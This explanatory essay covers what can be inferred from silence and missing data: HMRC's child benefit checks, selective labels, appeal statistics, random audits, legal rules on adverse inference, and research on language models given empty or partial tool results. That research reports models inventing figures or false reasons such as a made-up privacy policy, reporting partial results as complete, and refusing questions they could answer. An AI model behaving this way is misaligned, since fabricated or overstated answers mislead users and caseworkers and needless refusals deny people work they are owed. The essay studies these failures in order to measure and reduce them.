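HMRC's hit rate for its checks on families who seemed to have emigrated has the same weakness. The National Audit Office put the rate at 38% for the first rollout and reported that HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not respond. But its breakdown of the 23,794 cases does not count these claimants separately. It lists 9,010 claimants as confirmed ineligible, 8,829 as confirmed eligible, 5,327 as removed by the payroll check and 628 as still open.

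Those four groups add up to the total, so the silent people whose payments HMRC ended must be counted as either ineligible or open cases. HMRC had reopened 507 of the open cases because claimants challenged a finding of ineligibility, which leaves only 121 others. Almost all the silent people must therefore be among the "confirmed" ineligible.

Nobody has published how many there are. In January 2026 Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that 5,600 open cases belonged to people who had not responded to calls or letters and whom HMRC "deemed to have left the country" (transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). That number was roughly the total minus the closed cases, and HMRC later corrected the remainder to 10,000.

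According to the monthly figures that Marks published in September, HMRC had classed only about 1,000 of 13,800 closed cases as ineligible by the end of December. In January and February it closed another 9,500 and classed 8,600 of them, or nine in ten, as ineligible. One would expect such a sudden change if time had run out for people who had not replied, although some of the 8,600 may have admitted living abroad or sent poor evidence.

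If 5,600 of the 9,300 people whom HMRC classed as ineligible by July never replied, the hit rate was between 16% and 39%. If nearly everyone HMRC classed as ineligible after December never replied, the lower bound would be about 4%. Marks had predicted that the rate would settle between 30% and 50%. The final 39% only weakly confirms this prediction, because HMRC's rule for silent claimants helped to produce that figure.

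The true figure is probably much closer to 39% than to 4%. HMRC had stopped these families' payments, so a family with one child was losing more than £100 a month. It had also extended the deadline and let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, published by The Detail, quotes an internal document that lists "prompting customers to contact us" as a reason for suspending payments first. Silence after months without the money is better evidence of emigration than an unanswered letter. It is weaker evidence if the claimant or their partner earns more than £60,000, because they may have to repay some or all of the benefit through the tax system and so have less to lose.

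The uncertainty also affects HMRC's estimate that it saved £60 million, which is based on about 9,500 ineligible claims. If a family that did not respond was entitled to Child Benefit, the money that family lost is counted as a saving.

HMRC also told the National Audit Office that complaints had remained low and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. Those 51 people represent about one in 280 of the families whose payments it suspended and later cleared. But complaints were a poor measure of harm. Calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, while complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. HMRC has since apologised for what happened in those weeks, so there was certainly a problem that the number of complaints did not reveal. The £3,200 adds little further evidence, because it mostly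 reflects the same lack of complaints.

### Cases nobody investigated

A hit rate covers only the people an agency investigated, so it does not show how many ineligible people the agency missed. In its pilot, HMRC began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants but investigated only those the travel data had flagged. If just 1% of the other 195,738 had also moved abroad, HMRC would have missed nearly 2,000 families, almost as many as the 2,245 it found.

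Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using that paper's main example, bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court can later see whether that person misses a hearing or commits another crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as a move to foster care, only in the cases they chose to investigate.

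Worst-case bounds are usually too wide to help here. If an agency receives 10,000 claims, investigates 200 and finds 60 frauds, the true number of frauds is between 60 and 9,860.

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Lakkaraju and co-authors, and a 2018 study led by Jon Kleinberg, used the fact that courts assign cases to lenient and strict judges more or less at random. A benefits agency could compare its caseworkers in a similar way. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 claims at random. One investigates 50 and finds 20 frauds, while the other investigates 200 and finds 45. Since their claims should be alike, the first caseworker probably missed at least 25 frauds. The number of frauds among the 800 claims the second caseworker didn't investigate remains unknown.

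Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes from the known ones, giving more weight to investigated cases that resemble uninvestigated ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail even when the files record everything that influenced the decision. One reason is that staff may never investigate certain kinds of claim, which leaves no similar investigated cases to weight. If staff also relied on something missing from the files, such as a claimant's manner on the telephone, even claims that look identical on file may differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an evaluator may then be able to establish only a range for an algorithm's performance.

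De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill in missing outcomes. If all the caseworkers would pass over a certain kind of claim, the developer records those claims as honest. This is sensible if the caseworkers have good reasons, but if they all overlook the same kind of fraud, the model will learn to treat it as honest.

### Silence as training data

The problem gets worse when an agency records silence as fraud and then trains a model on its records. Suppose it investigates 1,000 people in each of two groups, one of which moves house much more often. In each group, 20% are ineligible, and the agency records all of them correctly. It also records eligible people as ineligible if they don't reply.

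| | Settled group | Mobile group |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 200 | 200 |
| Eligible but silent | 80 | 240 |
| Recorded as ineligible | 280 (28%) | 440 (44%) |

A model trained on these records will assign the mobile group a much higher risk. If the agency divides its next 2,000 investigations in proportion to the recorded cases, about 1,220 will go to the mobile group. If investigations of each group find cases at the same rate as before, the mobile group's share of recorded cases will rise from 61% to 71%, which seems to justify investigating it even more.

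Testing the model on past cases it has not seen will not expose the error, because those cases have the same false labels. A model that predicted eligibility perfectly would score worse on such a test than one that had learned to predict who doesn't answer letters. The agency can avoid this by recording "no reply" as a separate outcome and leaving those cases out of the training data until it has established the facts. The remaining data will still be unrepresentative, but the labels will be true.

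### What appeals can show

Appeals provide outcomes that do not depend on the original decision-maker. In February 2016 Michigan's state auditor found that only 8% of appeals against fraud findings by MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment system, had upheld the finding. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents this as a 92% error rate for the whole system.

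The people who appealed were not a random sample of the accused, so their results can't be assumed to hold for everyone. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The agency's later review is better evidence because it also covered people who had not appealed. It found that 85% of the fully automated findings were wrong, as were about 70% of all findings, including those involving staff. The appeals correctly indicated that errors were widespread but probably overstated the error rate.

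The same difficulty affects a much larger system, Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. These insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

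Successful appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials. An insurer that counted every unappealed denial as correct would report a 9% error rate. A critic who assumed that unappealed denials were like the appealed ones would report 81%. The worst-case bounds for the share of denials that an appeal would have overturned are 9% and 98%.

Two invented insurers show how little the success rate reveals. Each denies 1,000 requests, and every appeal reaches the right answer.

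| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 600 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 75 | 60 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 35 | 28 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 68% | 68% |

Insurer B makes twice as many mistakes, but its patients are less likely to appeal them, perhaps because the form is harder or the patients are sicker.

Real appeal rates vary widely too. In 2024 patients or doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser also had the lowest success rate, at 51%, so a low appeal rate doesn't necessarily mean that only the strongest cases go forward. The pattern differs in traditional Medicare, which the government runs. In 2022 doctors and patients appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport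 and won 26.3%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the latest success rates, for 2025. At the largest insurers, appeals over non-urgent requests succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% is not necessarily an improvement on the 80.7%, which covered all Medicare Advantage insurers and included urgent requests. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage also doesn't show that its insurers make worse initial decisions, because any appeal they reject goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage them to look more carefully and concede sooner.

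A successful appeal may also mean only that the doctor has sent a document missing from the original request. In that case, the denial was a reasonable response to an incomplete file, though the patient still had to wait. A success rate of 0% can also be ambiguous because, as KFF points out, insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received. It may mean that every appeal failed or that there were none.

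### Random audits of silent cases

An agency can replace most of these assumptions with a measurement by investigating a random sample of the cases it knows nothing about. Suppose it has flagged 10,000 people, in the same proportions as before, so that 3,000 never replied. It picks 200 of the 3,000 at random and finds out by telephone, home visits and other records whether they were eligible. If 80 of them turn out to be ineligible, the best estimate of the hit rate is

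30% + 30% × (80 / 200) = 42%

Allowing for chance in the choice of the sample, the range is about 40% to 44%, instead of 30% to 60%.

The sample must be random, and staff must pursue the people in it who are hard to find. If they replaced those people with others who answered the telephone, they would again leave out people who don't respond. Some people will remain out of reach, but they will add much less uncertainty than before. If the agency could not trace 20 of the 200, the bounds on the hit rate would be only three percentage points apart, before allowing for sampling error.

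The method also works for cases that nobody investigated. In the earlier example, an agency had found 60 frauds by investigating 200 of 10,000 claims. If it then checked 500 of the other 9,800 at random and found ten more, it could estimate that it had missed about 196 and caught only 23% of all fraud. Because fraud was rare in the sample, the true share could be from about 14% to 39%, and the agency would need a larger sample for a more precise estimate. These 500 cases would also be useful for training a model, because suspicion had not influenced their selection.

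Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed, after asking the doctors for any missing documents. They should record separately whether each denial was reasonable given the original file and whether the patient needed the treatment.

Random checks burden claimants, most of whom may be honest, and an agency should keep paying them while it checks. But HMRC would need only a small sample. Checking 300 claimants who never replied would be little more than 1% of the size of the first rollout. HMRC has said it has not yet found another data source that reliably improves its assessment of where people live, but that is mainly a problem for automatic checks on thousands of families. For a sample of 300, its staff could ask the children's schools.

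## Language models and agents faced with empty results

If HMRC's staff telephoned a school and nobody answered, they would know they still had to find out whether the child was enrolled there. An AI agent that checked a school database instead might receive the same message, "0 records found", if the child was not enrolled or if the database had parsed the request incorrectly.

### How different gaps produce the same text

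A language model cannot see a database directly. It writes a request, a program runs it, and the program adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the program leaves out a warning or a page of results, nothing in that text shows the gap. Suppose an agent is checking whether Denning earned anything at the garden centre.

| What happened | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| The garden centre reported no wages for her | "0 records found" |
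| The agent wrote the date in a format that the wage register doesn't recognise | "0 records found" |
| The register's server timed out and the program returned an empty list | "0 records found" |
| The register sent only the first 100 of 140 employees | A list of 100 names without hers |
| The scanner skipped page 3 of the employer's return | Pages 1, 2 and 4 as continuous text |

The result reflects what the employer reported only in the first row. The possibilities in the other rows lower the detection probability. If a register that holds 99% of jobs misreads one request in five, the detection probability falls to 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79%. An empty result then multiplies the odds against employment by 4.8 instead of 100, so an even chance that Denning had a job would fall to 17% instead of 1%.

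*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service that misreads requests in this way. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned no results and no error message. When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when they left it out. A misread request can therefore produce too many results as well as none.

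Search engines that look for relevant passages hide gaps in another way. In experiments in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the tool returned the same number of passages even after the researchers deleted the ones containing the answer, so the model had no sign that the useful passages were gone.

### Michigan's case reader

Agencies already use AI to read benefit files. Michigan's tool for checking food assistance cases runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*. Vertex AI is a platform for building generative AI and other machine learning applications, so the tool probably uses a language model.

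The tool only flags discrepancies, and the state says eligibility staff still make every decision. David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, said staff could review relatively few cases by hand, while the tool would scan every case and pick out those most likely to contain an error. The tool therefore affects which families' files staff examine closely.

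The department also uses software that reads scanned documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures, which staff can verify. If that software skips a page, the case reader might flag the missing income as a discrepancy, or it might add up the remaining pay stubs and find nothing wrong. A false flag at least brings the file to a person's attention, whereas staff may have no reason to open a file that isn't flagged. The department's statements to Michigan Advance did not cover how the case reader treats missing documents.

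### The same facts with different coverage

To handle a gap correctly, a model has to work out what its source covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of questions in five fields, including grant eligibility and medical contraindications. Each pair repeats the same question with the same facts and changes only the description of the source.

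In one question, the model must say whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the conference's "master index", so the right answer is "no". In the other, they come from its "highlights digest", which would leave out most papers, so the right answer is "unknown".

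Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. When the evidence does not mention the fact, "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

which means that the scope of the evidence contains the whole scope of the question. Half the pairs test this second condition with a source that is complete for something narrower. A full index of a conference's main track cannot show that no paper in any track had a certain title, just as a complete staff list from the city council cannot show that a claimant has no job.

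Min and colleagues counted over-closure (a wrong "no") and under-closure (a wrong "unknown") separately, because a model that always answers "no" gets half the questions right, as does one that always answers "unknown". The table gives the over-closure rate first, then the under-closure rate.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
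| The rule for answering "no" | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| The rule, and "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| The rule, then a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| A structured certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

Without special instructions, the models answered both questions in a pair correctly only 43%, 48% and 23% of the time.

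The models did worst on sources whose incompleteness was only implied, such as the highlights digest. Across the four main prompts (no instructions, the rule, the rule with reasoning, and the certificate), they correctly answered "unknown" in 0% to 28% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They answered 82% to 100% of cases correctly on the matching complete sources, but mainly because they answered "no" to nearly everything.

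Treating a highlights digest as a full list is much harder to defend than doubting that a "master index" with three titles is complete. The researchers' design set the right answers, and a reader might question the one for the index. But that doubt concerns the complete sources, where the models mostly gave the expected answer.

### Why better instructions did not solve the problem

Instructions often changed how readily a model answered "unknown" without making it better at recognising incomplete sources. When the researchers told Qwen to choose "unknown" if in doubt, its over-closure fell by 14 percentage points, but its under-closure rose by 17. Asking Qwen to review its first answer shifted it further towards "unknown", while the same request made Gemma answer "no" more often.

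Step-by-step reasoning helped more, and all three models got more pairs right with it. The gains came largely from pairs in which the text stated whether a list was complete. With the rule and reasoning, the models solved 95% to 100% of these pairs, but only 6% to 15% of those in which the type of source merely implied whether the list was complete. Reasoning made Qwen less accurate on sources with too narrow a scope. The models could apply the rule once they knew what a source covered, but they often misjudged its coverage.

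The certificates support this explanation. Instead of answering directly, the model filled in three fields: what the question covers, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether the evidence is complete for the question. Min and colleagues found the earliest wrong field in each incorrect certificate. It was the description of the evidence in 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. About a quarter of each model's errors began with a wrong description of the question. In the rest, which made up 31% of Haiku's errors and 1% of Gemma's, both descriptions were adequate but the final judgement was wrong. What a model wrote in the fields may differ from how it reached its answer, but it gives a reviewer a specific claim to check.

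Much the same pattern appeared with 533 sets of questions about real conference proceedings and drug labels. When Haiku filled in a certificate for the proceedings, it correctly answered "no" for 96% of the complete lists of titles and "unknown" for all the lists that were complete but too narrow. It correctly answered "unknown" for just 12% of the lists that were missing some titles. By contrast, when Qwen was given the rule without reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those with complete lists.

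All three models are small, so these percentages should not be applied to larger models, which may do much better. The results are more concerning for an agency that uses a small model to save money.

### Noticing what has gone

CROWN-QA specifies what the model should look for, but a caseworker often has to notice without prompting that a page or document is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this skill. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and shortened versions and asked them to list the missing lines.

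Each model received a score from 0 to 100, losing points for missing a deleted line or listing one that was still there. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Yet a simple program could have solved every task by comparing the two versions line by line.

The models were far better at finding additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5. The same models had scored 74, 33 and 30 at finding deleted lines.

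Their explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the pieces of its input against each other. Attention can single out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67 to 83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the markers also show how many gaps there are and where, which would help any reader.

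These models date from 2025 or earlier. The AbsenceBench site, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved. An agent that can run code could also avoid the problem by writing a program to compare the versions, but a benefit file usually has no complete version to compare against.

The agency knows which documents it asked for, so it can supply the markers itself. If it requested payslips for April, May and June and received only those for April and June, the file can include the line "May payslip: not received". A list of required documents serves the same purpose, because the model can check whether each one is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar result with AI-written medical notes. Models that checked the notes for errors were poor at finding omissions, and when the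 researchers used an automated search to improve the instructions, the best-performing version had the model go through the items one by one.

### Declining to answer

Even a model that notices a gap may answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered definitively. In one, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rested on false premises or had no known answer.

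Results varied widely between the 20 sets of questions. Some models declined almost all the questions in a set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones in the same family. The medical results are worrying for benefit decisions, because an incomplete claim is more like a medical question with missing details than a question nobody can answer.

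Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. The reasoning versions sometimes invented the missing facts, and their written reasoning often expressed doubt that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable but fail to decline it.

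This seems to conflict with the results of CROWN-QA, where step-by-step reasoning helped. One possible explanation is that developers often train reasoning models on problems with a definite answer and reward them for getting it right, so the models get little training in declining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward biases models towards confident answers. Instructions describing when not to answer made both kinds of model decline more often, without making them decline many more answerable questions.

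*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions that allowed them to abstain. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, the models abstained more often, but by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

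Differences between the models were much larger. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Astra's rate therefore rose to about 74% when the answer was missing, so its abstention is only weak evidence that the answer is missing, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 (74% divided by 63%). The questions are about Arctic science, so Astra may often have abstained because it lacked the knowledge to answer, which would be reasonable. Abstaining that often would be harder to justify for a model reading a benefit file, because the facts it needs are either in the file or not.

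Models can also decline to answer when they have enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on documents supplied with the question, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. In a benefit office, such a refusal could lead to a letter asking a claimant for a document they had already sent.

### Tools that fail without an error message

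Whether a model reports a failed search honestly depends heavily on how the tool labels the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value that the result did not support, or declined for a false reason such as an invented privacy policy.

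Under the study's standard instructions, none of the answers was dishonest when the tool marked its result "error". When it marked the result "ok", 8% of answers were dishonest if the result was empty and 45% if the word "redacted" replaced the value.

The researchers then required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. The measure is promising and easy to add, but every retrieval in the test had failed, so the experiment could not show whether the extra line would also make the model reject good results.

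Incomplete results are harder to catch than empty ones. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and made the tools fail in nine ways. In one task, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and an agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent totalling a claimant's payslips could similarly report half a year's income as the whole year's if the file stops in June.

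Across all the agents, 38% of runs with a partial result ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, compared with 15% when the system denied permission. To check that the tool's output caused the difference, the researchers varied only that output.

| What the tool returned | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| A misleading partial result | 35% |
| A valid but empty result | 20% |
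| A message that the data was unavailable | 16% |

Sethi and colleagues found dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases with a truncated result, but their truncation removed the value the model needed, which made the gap obvious. Missing data is harder to notice when a table is cut in half, because the remaining part can look complete.

Telling the agents not to invent values reduced the overall rate of such answers from 17% to 14%, but it did not help with partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not detected the missing rows has no basis for treating its answer as invented. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised the overall rate to 26%, so reasoning gave some protection here too.

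Kaynar and colleagues also added a second model and code to check the agents' work. This reduced wrong or unsupported answers to 11% overall, but only to 32% for partial results. The code checked whether the figures in an answer matched what the tools had returned, and a total calculated from half a table matches the half they returned. To catch the error, the checker would need outside information, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

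### What users hear after an empty search

Li and colleagues used live commercial services to study what models tell users when a search comes back empty. They ran 12 models on everyday requests, and in 94 runs the final search returned nothing because the service had not recognised a term. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after an empty search.

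The models tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts succeeded. They used synonyms such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only terms from its own list and had published just one of them. When the researchers put the full list into the tool's machine-readable description, failures on that request fell from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, but this result is unfavorable to the services on it.

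A government register may well have the same fault. If an agent searches an employment register for "part-time" and the register uses the code "PT", the search will return nothing even if the claimant has a part-time job. The agency can prevent this by giving the agent the accepted codes and making the register reject any term it doesn't recognise. In the study, all 111 malformed requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, but of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed without an error.

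*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents warned about a suspect result often mention the warning and lower their stated confidence, but most still use the result unless they have been told that they may abstain. The paper instead proposes testing each result against properties that any correct result must have, and having the software around the model enforce the outcome. With faults in a quarter of the results, this method kept wrong answers to 3.3% of those given, compared with about 25% without protection, but left a third of the tasks unanswered.

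### Asking for the missing fact

When information is missing in a benefit case, the most useful response is often a question. A caseworker knows what to do next after reading "What did the garden centre pay her in week three?" but not after reading "I cannot tell." Kirichenko and colleagues gave both kinds of response the same credit because they measured only whether a model avoided a definite answer.

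*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes an attempt to train a small model to decline unanswerable questions and then give a clarification. It scores the clarification's quality separately, and notes that earlier benchmarks were not designed to measure this. For a benefits agency, the score would also have to reflect the burden on the claimant, because a model could find every missing fact by asking for 20 documents, much as HMRC's 73-question letter did.

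### Testing a model on benefit files

None of these experiments gave a model a claimant's file with a document missing and asked it to decide the claim. CROWN-QA comes closest because it asks about grant eligibility, but it allows only the answers "no" and "unknown". It therefore cannot show whether a model would weigh an unanswered letter correctly. The experiments scored the models' answers but did not measure whether a caseworker reading them would notice that information was missing.

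An agency could test this with closed cases whose files it knows to be complete. It would remove one document from each of several hundred files, marking the gap in only some of them, and leave several hundred other files intact. A model should reach the original decision on the intact files. When a document is missing, the model should ask for it if the decision depends on it and otherwise decide the case, as with Elsa, whose income ruled her out wherever she had lived.

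The scoring should allow for partial answers. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, allows an agent whose tool has failed to give a result if it clearly labels the parts it could not verify. The agent fails if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete. Michigan could apply the same standard to its case reader, then give the output to eligibility staff and count how many of the missing pay stubs they catch.

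## What the law infers from silence, and what it requires first

A caseworker who notices that a pay stub is missing still has to decide what its absence means. Judges faced similar questions long before agencies used software, and they generally allow an adverse inference only if an innocent person in the same position would probably have spoken.

### Silence in civil cases

The US Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) concerned a Rhode Island prisoner whom officers accused of inciting a disturbance. The prison's disciplinary board told Palmigiano that he could remain silent but that it would hold his silence against him. He said nothing, and the board put him in "punitive segregation" for 30 days.

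In Baxter v. Palmigiano, the US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not forbid adverse inferences against people who refuse to testify in civil cases. It applied the same rule to prison discipline, but stressed that Palmigiano's silence alone could not have supported the prison disciplinary board's decision. State law required substantial evidence, and the board also had evidence from written reports, which Palmigiano had seen the day before and did not dispute. In earlier cases, public employees and contractors had automatically lost their jobs or contracts for refusing to answer questions and give up their immunity. The court had ruled against those penalties, which treated silence as a final admission of guilt.

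The court also quoted John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, where the test is whether it would have been "natural for the person to make the assertion in question". This test is a likelihood ratio expressed in words. Under it, Denning's silence is weak evidence because she never saw the agency's letter.

Justice William Brennan dissented because he thought the board had punished Palmigiano for using a constitutional right. He added that innocent people also use this right, because they fear an answer will connect them with a crime they did not commit.

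A court may decline to draw the inference even when a party could easily have produced the evidence. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman claimed that Royal Mail had rejected his applications for other jobs in the company because of racial discrimination, and Royal Mail did not call the managers who had rejected him. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal had not erred by declining to hold this against the company. It said tribunals should use common sense and consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could have said and what other evidence there was.

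### Silence in criminal trials

American criminal courts are stricter. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a man on trial for murder did not testify. The prosecutor told the jury that the defendant must know how the victim was injured and had chosen not to explain. The judge told jurors they could treat the defendant's silence about facts he knew as a sign that the evidence against him was true. The US Supreme Court ruled six to two that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may invite a jury to treat silence as evidence of guilt.

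The court's main reason was that such comments penalize people for using a constitutional right, which is true however informative silence is. It also gave reasons to doubt that silence indicates guilt. An honest person may be too timid or nervous to testify well, or may fear that the jury will hear about old convictions. Ten years later, in *United States v. Hale*, the court reasoned that a suspect who did not answer a police question about money could "as easily" have been relying on his right to silence as preparing to invent a story. If both explanations are equally likely to produce silence, the likelihood ratio is one.

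The strongest opposition came from the Department of Justice Office of Legal Policy, whose *Adverse Inferences from Silence* (1989) argued that these limits keep relevant evidence from juries and weaken the incentive to testify. The report found no reason to think that the limits protect innocent people overall, and suggested that they might do the opposite.

English law allows courts to draw inferences from a suspect's silence, but only under certain conditions. Under section 34 of the *Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994*, a court may draw "such inferences as appear proper" if a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he did not mention when police questioned him under caution, and that he could reasonably have been expected to mention. A jury may therefore consider why a defendant with an alibi did not tell the police about it. The section does not apply to silence at a police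 station if the suspect had no chance to consult a solicitor, and no court may convict someone solely on such an inference.

In *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered a similar law in Northern Ireland. Police had found Murray on the stairs of a house where the IRA, a paramilitary group, had held a man captive and forced him to record a confession. The captive said he had seen Murray pulling tape out of a cassette, and police found the tangled tape. Murray never explained why he was there, and the trial judge drew strong inferences from this.

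The European court accepted those inferences. It held that a conviction cannot rest "solely or mainly" on silence, but that a judge may weigh silence when the evidence clearly calls for an explanation. Silence cannot strengthen a prosecution case that is too weak to need an answer. However, the court also found that the police had breached Murray's right to a fair trial by denying him a lawyer for 48 hours, as The Independent reported in *Delayed access to lawyer infringed fair trial*. Parliament added the condition about solicitors to section 34 in 1999.

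Bayes' theorem supports the requirement for other evidence. Suppose guilty suspects are three times as likely to stay silent as innocent ones. Silence then raises a 5% chance of guilt to only 14%, but an 80% chance to 92%. Strong evidence can also increase that ratio, because an innocent person has more reason to explain a tangled tape than to answer a vague suspicion. An agency gives a claimant much less reason to reply if it asks her to "confirm her circumstances" without telling her what its data match found.

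### Lost electronic evidence

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set out what a federal court may do when a party has lost electronic information, such as e-mails a company deleted. The rule applies if the party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm.

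According to the text of the rule reproduced by e-Discovery Team, a judge may impose harsher measures only with proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party. *Amended Rule 37(e)* notes that judges may not avoid these conditions by relying on state law or their own inherent powers.

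Federal appeals courts had previously disagreed about whether negligence could be enough for an adverse inference. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, several had accepted that it could, and the new rule did not change the law for physical evidence. Allman (2024) describes the standard for electronic evidence as "specific intent".

The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through carelessness may have favoured either side. A program that deletes every e-mail after 90 days removes helpful and damaging messages alike, so their absence is not evidence of what they said. But someone who deletes selected messages after receiving a legal claim probably knows what was in them. By this logic, Australians who had thrown away old payslips before Robodebt asked for them had done nothing to justify an inference against them.

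### When silence signals the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out when silence should count as the worst possible news, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists now call this the unravelling argument. It concerned sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it can also describe a benefit claim.

Suppose a benefit falls as savings rise, and equal numbers of applicants have savings of €0, €2,000, €4,000, €6,000 and €8,000. Anyone can send the agency a bank statement for free, and nobody can forge one. The agency first assumes that people who send no statement have the average savings of €4,000. Applicants with €0 or €2,000 will then send their statements, because that gets them a larger benefit.

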